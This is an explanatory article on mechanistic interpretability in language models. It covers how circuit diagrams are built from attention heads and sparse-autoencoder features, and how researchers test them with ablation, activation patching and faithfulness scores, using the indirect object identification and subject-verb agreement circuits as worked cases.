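# Partial circuit diagrams in language models: how they are assembled from features and tested across tasks

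## What a circuit diagram of a language model is

A circuit diagram of a language model is a drawing of some of the internal steps the model takes to turn a prompt into its next word. Boxes stand for parts of the model or patterns of activity inside it, and arrows stand for the influence of one box on another. The diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model's procedures come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those procedures are. Two diagrams of the same model can look quite different because researchers choose what counts as a box and how many prompts the diagram covers.

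### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block made of simple units called neurons. An attention head takes information from one token's vector and adds it to another's. An MLP block works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

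Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this architecture that later work on circuits builds on. At each token position there is a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the token itself. Every head and every MLP block reads from the sum, computes something, and adds its output back. If r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) the output of the attention heads and m(i) the output of the MLP block, then

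r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

and a(i) is in turn a plain sum over the separate heads. What a head has added stays in the stream unless a later part adds something that cancels it.

Because of this addition, the model is a graph with many long-range connections. The output of a head in layer 2 is still a term in the sum at layer 9, so a head in layer 9 can read it directly. We can draw the graph with a node for each head and each MLP block, and an arrow from each node to every later node that could read its output. The arrows only run forward, so the graph has no loops. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 heads and MLP blocks in the small model Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, which allows nearly 700,000 possible arrows in Qwen3 4B. If the nodes are individual MLP neurons instead, the models in their study have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes.

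### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and features

Attention heads and MLP blocks are convenient boxes for a circuit diagram, but they are coarse, since a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Neurons are the obvious finer unit, but they are often hard to label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a visual property shared by all three and found none. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the diagram's arrows hard to label as well as its boxes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

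The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to squeeze five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, no longer at right angles.

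This scheme works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose the five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and only the first is active, with strength 1. The reading along its own direction is 1, but the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. These false readings are called interference, and the network can remove them by subtracting a small constant and setting any negative results to zero. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, the reading along the direction between them is 0.62, although its feature is absent, while the reading for each active feature is only 0.19. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition for the scheme to work as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer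 features than patterns of active features.

A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a unit that another network has learned to extract from them, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in the 2022 paper without committing to one, and later researchers found features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. In practice, researchers train sparse autoencoders or transcoders to find features, and treat whatever the trained network extracts as a feature.

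### Circuits, and how a diagram can be partial

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Work on language models first used a coarser definition. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour, and the nodes in their example are attention heads. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that the circuit one finds therefore depends on how one draws the graph, selects the arrows and measures performance.

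Any diagram small enough to read leaves out most of the graph. The simplest way to shrink the graph is to discard influences below a threshold, but a study can also exclude a whole class of parts. Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to end a sentence, a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the right name after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads and no MLP blocks, yet when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The diagram may be correct about the heads, but the heads depend on MLP blocks that it omits.

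Diagrams made of features have a further gap, because the features never reproduce the model's activity exactly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues found that their features left 1 to 15% of the variance in their small model's activations unexplained. The newest kind of diagram, the attribution graph, traces influences through a substitute model in which learned features replace the MLP blocks (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

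### Ablation and activation patching

To learn whether a part matters, researchers change it and watch the output. The crudest change is ablation, which removes the part's contribution. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, likely because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts may rely on an earlier part's average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the ordinary task sentences one name always appears twice, so averaging over those would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

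Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a part's activation with the activation the same part had on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

1. Clean run. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of the parts under study.
2. Corrupted run. Give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
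3. Patched run. Give it the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value saved in the clean run, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched part carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every part shows where that information is.

A circuit diagram made by activation patching shows only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds parts that respond to which politician is named, but misses any part that registers that the answer is a country, because that part does the same thing on both prompts. The result also depends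 on how the prompt is corrupted. Earlier work on factual recall added random noise to the subject of the sentence and found that the effects in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly in the MLP blocks around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject, a landmark, with the name of another landmark, the peak nearly vanished. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that do not occur in normal use, but they do not claim that the earlier peak was an illusion.

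Patching a part in this way tests a box in the diagram. Testing an arrow requires path patching, a variant in which only one chosen later part receives the changed activation and everything else receives the old value. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether part A affects the output through part B, or affects it directly while B only adjusts the strength of the signal.

### The logit difference, with an example

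How far has the output moved? Most studies answer with the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. On a single prompt, a difference of that size would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are close to linear in it, so a part that adds 1 to the difference does so regardless of what the other parts add. Probabilities are less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong name's logit, so it helps to look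 at the two logits separately.

Zhang and Nanda scale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and −3.0 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run), where "Rome" is the better answer. Patching the output of one MLP block from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 0.5, so the block restores (0.5 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 3.5 / 7.0, or 50% of the effect. A part that makes the right answer less likely would get a negative share, and the shares of different parts need not add up to 100%.

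### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose we reverse the experiment by copying the same block's activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower run, and the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 2.6. This is a loss of 1.4 out of 7.0, or 20%, whereas the block restored 50% in the earlier experiment. The percentages can differ because the two experiments test different things. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary to keep the behaviour.

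Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. If a behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back and corrupting A has no effect. Real models contain both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. A researcher who tested only whether the main heads were necessary might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

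A component that brings back a model's answer when restored may not be sufficient on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron that responds to both words raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but only because its saved value was computed from the head's output. A stricter test keeps a whole candidate circuit and ablates everything else.

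Under that stricter test, a task can have few necessary parts but still require a very large set of parts to run on its own. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models handle the distinction between living and non-living things. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges destroyed over 90% of the measured effect in every model, although the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that take images as well as text. Performance on directional relations fell steadily as the researchers ablated more of the important heads, yet no small group of heads could do the task alone. Sufficiency passed one half only when 71 to 100% of all heads stayed in place. A diagram of the few necessary heads in these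 models would identify real causes, but it would not show a mechanism that can do the task by itself.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Two scores turn these ideas into numbers for a circuit as a whole. Let m be a measure of performance, usually the average logit difference. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C mean-ablated, m(M∖C) for the model with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues, and after them Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

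faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1: the circuit does as well as the model. The ideal completeness is, confusingly, 0: with the circuit gone, nothing remains that can do the task. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the rest of the model without it 1.2, then faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. (Attribution graphs have a "completeness score" too, but it measures something else, and there a high value is good.)

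The second score accounts for redundancy. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A diagram of one circuit is perfectly faithful but misses half the mechanism. Ablating that circuit reveals the omission, because the model still produces the answer using the other. Their test was stricter than the formula above. It requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they could only test a sample.

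### One prompt or a whole task

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while the IOI circuit describes a task, which covers a whole family of sentences. Arora and colleagues note that the relevant nodes and the connections between them may depend on the input, so building a task circuit requires combining many prompts. Li and Subramani compute a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the highest-scoring nodes. Their task circuit then includes every node that appears in at least a chosen share of those circuits. A head that appears in 600 of them is included at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

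The two kinds of diagram need different evidence. For a single prompt, it is enough in principle to intervene on the boxes during that prompt and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompts tested, so success on one prompt does not show that the diagram holds for others. A task circuit has to work on examples that were not used to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a combination of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit substituted for the original preserves it, and the effect transfers to held-out examples.

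If a model uses one route for half the prompts in a task and another route for the other half, a circuit built from average effects may contain both routes, even though the model never uses both on the same prompt. A circuit can also score well on average but fail on some prompts.

Researchers can also easily misjudge what counts as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for several wordings of the IOI task in GPT-2, each found on one wording and then scored on the others. When the search used a fast approximation to patching, the circuit found on plain two-person sentences had a faithfulness of −0.62 on three-person sentences. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the fully ablated model. But the circuit scored only 0.07 on the two-person sentences themselves, so the search had barely found a working circuit.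 Its failure on three-person sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the two wordings differently.

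## Circuits made of attention heads, and the first comparisons between tasks, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. To their knowledge, their work was the most detailed attempt yet to reverse-engineer something a language model does with ordinary text. Over the next year, other researchers applied similar methods to more tasks and began to ask whether a model uses the same attention heads for different tasks.

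### The indirect object identification circuit

A simple way to solve the IOI task is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this gives "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

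They then traced the computation backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. At each token position, the later head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position and the more of the value there it copies.

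To measure these influences separately, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Suppose we want to know how much head 7.3 (layer 7, head 3) affects the queries of the heads that copy the name to the output. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
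2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give head 7.3 the output it had on the second sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original values, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the queries that the copying heads would now form.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded queries in place, and let everything after them recompute.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

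A large fall means the path matters. Step 2 freezes the other heads but not the MLP blocks, so an arrow between two heads can include the effects of MLP blocks between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about where in a network a behaviour happens.

Wang and colleagues began by searching the paths that lead directly to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. They copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

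To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the researchers used path patching on their queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". These four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read from the second "John". Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then led to heads that detect the repetition. Some of them attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others are induction heads, a type already known from earlier work, which predict "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, the induction heads help mark where the first "John" was.

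The full circuit has seven groups of heads:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
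| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in activations from sentences with other names or with the names swapped. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 if the name is random. The position signal therefore had the larger effect. Wang and colleagues could not establish what it consisted of, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John".

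On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It also passed the strict completeness test for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, a gap close to the model's original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways to do the task that the diagram doesn't show.

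The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well should confuse it. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when such a sentence was added, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

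### The same heads in a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) pointed out that if every task had its own circuit, a full set of circuits could be no easier to understand than the model itself. They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt begins with a solved example, then gives a new list, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did poorly on this, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the new list, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

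The two tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to copy one of a few candidate words from the prompt, and in both a repeated word helps identify the answer. In IOI, the model must avoid the repeated name. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is "pencil", and the model must copy the colour beside its first mention.

Merullo and colleagues first repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads, but the negative mover head, 19.1, worked differently in this larger model. It attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit, which helps the model. It was also the most important single head for the logit difference.

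Path patching on Colored Objects then gave a circuit with three stages. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Three heads that the researchers called content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) bring information about the question to the last token. Mover heads then copy a colour to the output, and most of them also copy the name in IOI. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

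To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage. This left 32 distinct heads across the two circuits, of which 25, or 78%, were in both. This percentage is called the Jaccard overlap. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit.

Some of the four missing heads were active on Colored Objects. The inhibition heads attended to both the right and wrong colours, and they slightly hurt performance. Patching in their activations from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is doing nothing.

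### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

If the inhibition heads work as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention at the last token equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
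|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes, and it changed the mover heads as expected from the IOI circuit. On prompts the model already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, which shows only that both tasks depend on the same heads. A head could copy names in one task and do something unrelated in the other, and it would still count as shared. The intervention takes a claim about how one group of heads affects another, learned from sentences about people and shops, and tests it on questions about coloured objects. The movers' attention changes as the claim predicts.

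The rise in accuracy calls for more caution, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to point the heads at them, and so gave the model part of the answer. The gain from the negative mover is weak evidence of a shared circuit, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Without the intervention, GPT-2 medium does not use its inhibition heads effectively on Colored Objects. The experiment shows that the connection between inhibition heads and movers still works on a very different kind of prompt, but not that the model normally uses it to solve both tasks.

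The 78% figure is not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects after noticing that its solution resembled the IOI circuit. They also traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium. For the first, completing a range of years with a later year, only 3 of the circuit's 18 components were also in the IOI circuit. For the second, naming capital cities, 4 of 16 were, all of them mover heads. These fractions include MLP blocks and use only the new circuit's size as the denominator, so they are not strictly comparable with the 78%, but the gap is large.

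The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 large, the two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task's output. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, but four of the ten IOI heads still acted as movers on both tasks. A larger model may carry out the same steps with different heads, which a count of shared heads would not show.

### Continuing numerals, number words and months

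Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared tasks that are much more alike: continuing sequences of numerals, number words or months. Their prompts for GPT-2 small placed the sequence among other words, for example in a list of people born in February, March and April. They went through the model repeatedly, ablating one head or MLP block at a time and discarding it if the logit difference stayed above 80% of the full model's. They then used path patching to find the connections between the remaining components.

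Several important parts appeared in all three circuits, and Lan and colleagues proposed a role for each:

- Head 4.4 detects members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months to one another but not the numerals.
- Head 7.11 carries this information to the last token.
- Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and raises the logit of the one after it.
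- MLP block 9 appears to do most of the work of finding the next member. For most prompts the right answer was not the model's leading prediction before this block, but it was afterwards.

Removing any of the three heads reduced performance on each task by at least 27%, and removing MLP block 9 reduced it by more than 90%. The role of head 9.1 is less clear for months than for numbers. When Lan and colleagues passed single tokens through the head's weights, numerals and number words usually produced their successors, but no month produced the next month. "February" could produce "third", as if the month were being used as a position in a list.

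The study also included an early transfer test, in which a circuit found on one task has to perform another. Lan and colleagues kept one circuit, ablated everything else, and measured the share of the full model's logit difference that remained:

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
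| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit failed on all three tasks even though the test left every MLP block in place, so the choice of heads matters. The numerals circuit handled months better than the full model did, perhaps because the ablation removed heads that pushed the model away from the right answer. The months circuit transferred less well and retained less than half of the performance on numerals. The tasks share a core set of heads, but some need additional heads.

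Lan and colleagues found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. They removed all the heads in a sequence circuit, between 80 and 90 of the model's 1,024. Depending on the circuit, the model failed on 98 to 100% of the two-digit additions it could normally do. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on 33%. They took this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. The result shows that addition needs some of those heads, but it does not show that the heads do the same job in both tasks.

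### Reuse, and the trouble with heads as units

These studies led many researchers to believe that language models reuse algorithmic parts. Merullo and colleagues hoped it might be possible to explain large models through "a relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks". If so, work on one task would help with the next. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes more narrowly from the same experiments that reuse can occur but should not be presumed in a new setting. Li and Subramani have since found that unrelated tasks share components too.

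The more immediate difficulty was that one head can serve several unrelated purposes. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", and found them in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They also found that when one such head in Pythia-1.4B helped to predict ordinary text, the text often continued a sequence, but the head also helped to complete acronyms.

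Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few active features, and looked at the ten features most tied to each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two things. That estimate depends on human judgement of which features are related, but the researchers confirmed one case by ablation. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, also copies digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses. Removing it hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

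A label such as "backup name mover" therefore describes what a head does on one kind of prompt. Ablation cannot show what else the head does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not which function the task needed. Two tasks could use the same head for different functions. A single function can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into smaller learned units and reports that about a quarter of them were spread across more than one head.

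The link between inhibition heads and movers, the best-tested part of the IOI circuit, uses only a small part of each head. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the weights of each inhibition head in GPT-2 small into 64 components and found that one or two of them carried most of the signal to the main name mover. By scaling a single component of head 8.10 up or down, they controlled whether the mover avoided the first or second name in the sentence.

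Kissane and colleagues also found three features that carried the position signal Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. All three responded to whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they patched in activations from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and a different distance between the two mentions, but with the name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

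## Sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits, 2024

Because one attention head can have several jobs, researchers began in 2024 to build circuits out of learned features instead of attention heads. Marks and colleagues used the features of sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations at one place in the network. A few months later, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders, whose features approximate what an MLP block computes. Both methods produce diagrams that include the contents of MLP blocks, which the IOI circuit had left out.

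### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each place they want to study, such as the output of the MLP block in layer 3. If x is the activation vector at that place, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line encodes the activation. The matrix E and the vector c turn x into a list f with one number for each feature, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The second line reconstructs the activation. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, so Df adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength, and b is a constant baseline. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction x̂ is the error term:

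ε = x − x̂

Dunefsky and colleagues offer a made-up illustration. At the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might express the activation as a personal pronoun feature plus an indirect object feature plus a feature for playing sports. Nobody chooses these features in advance. They come out of training, which minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum of the activations, multiplied by a constant λ, is the sparsity penalty. An SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to reconstruct x, and most of them use a large number of features at once. The sparsity penalty raises the loss for those solutions, so the solution with the lowest loss is usually a small set of features that each capture a pattern common in the training text. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but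 increases the reconstruction error. A penalty on the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The SAEs covered the token embeddings and every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each had 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000, of which roughly 1,900 were active at a typical token. Replacing the real activation at any one location with its SAE reconstruction preserved 88 to 99% of the model's predictive performance, measured against zero ablation.

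The features were also easier to understand than neurons. People with a background in machine learning looked at text on which each unit was active and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and features with a large effect on an agreement task averaged 62.3.

### Scoring features and arrows

Since x equals the reconstruction plus the error, researchers can write the model's computation in terms of features and errors without changing its output. The graph has a node for each feature and error term at each token, and researchers then look for the few nodes that matter.

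Marks and colleagues begin with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (corrupted). Let m be a measure of the output, for instance log P("is") − log P("are"). The indirect effect of a feature with activation a is the change in m under activation patching:

effect = m(clean input, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean input)

An exact answer takes one run of the model for each feature at each token, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of features and many pairs of sentences.

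Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The gradient of m with respect to a feature is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation changes, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every feature. The estimate is then

estimated effect = gradient × (corrupted activation − clean activation)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2.0 on the clean input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.6. The estimated effect of patching it is 0.6 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.9, so m should fall by 0.9 and the odds of "is" against "are" should fall to about 41% of their original value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node in the graph.

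The estimate treats the gradient as constant from 2.0 to 0.5. When Marks and colleagues compared it with exact patching on 30 sentences, it was usually close, but it was too small for the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. If the gradient in the example rose as the activation fell, and averaged 0.8, the estimated effect would be 1.2 in size instead of 0.9. This is more accurate but takes more computation, because the averaging has to proceed through the network stage by stage. Researchers also apply integrated gradients to the edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

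An arrow from an earlier feature u to a later feature d needs its own score, which multiplies three numbers:

edge effect = (change in m per unit of d) × (direct change in d per unit of u) × (corrupted u − clean u)

"Direct" means that everything between u and d stays fixed, so the arrow's score excludes influence that travels through a third feature. If the feature in the example raises a later feature by 0.4 per unit, and that later feature raises m by 0.5 per unit, the arrow's score is 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.3, which is a third of the feature's total effect.

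Marks and colleagues average the scores over all the pairs and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They use a second threshold to select the arrows. When all the sentences follow one template, they treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes. In ordinary text, where positions have no fixed meaning, they add up a feature's effects over the whole input and treat it as one node.

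Error terms stay in the graph as nodes and are scored the same way as features. A high score shows that influence passes through activity the SAE did not capture, but nobody can look up what that activity means. Marks and colleagues draw errors as triangles and features as rectangles in the finished diagrams.

When a task has no natural corrupted input, Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero. Zero ablation gave noisy results on attention heads, but Hanna and Mueller (2024) write in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that it suits features better. A feature is active only when it moves the activation away from its mean, so zero is a sensible neutral value.

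### Subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence

Marks and colleagues tested the method on a task that linguists know well, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They used Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B, for which SAEs were already public, and four sentence structures:

| Structure | Example | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
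| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The two inputs in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers found circuits using one set of pairs and scored them on another. They also used the same procedure to build circuits from neurons.

| Circuit | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
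|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

The comparison flatters the features. The feature circuits include error nodes, and each of those is a whole vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, whereas a neuron is a single number. Without the error nodes of the residual stream, the feature circuits performed much worse. Removing only the error nodes of the attention layers and MLP blocks did less damage. (Arora and colleagues reran this benchmark in 2026, with results more favourable to neurons.)

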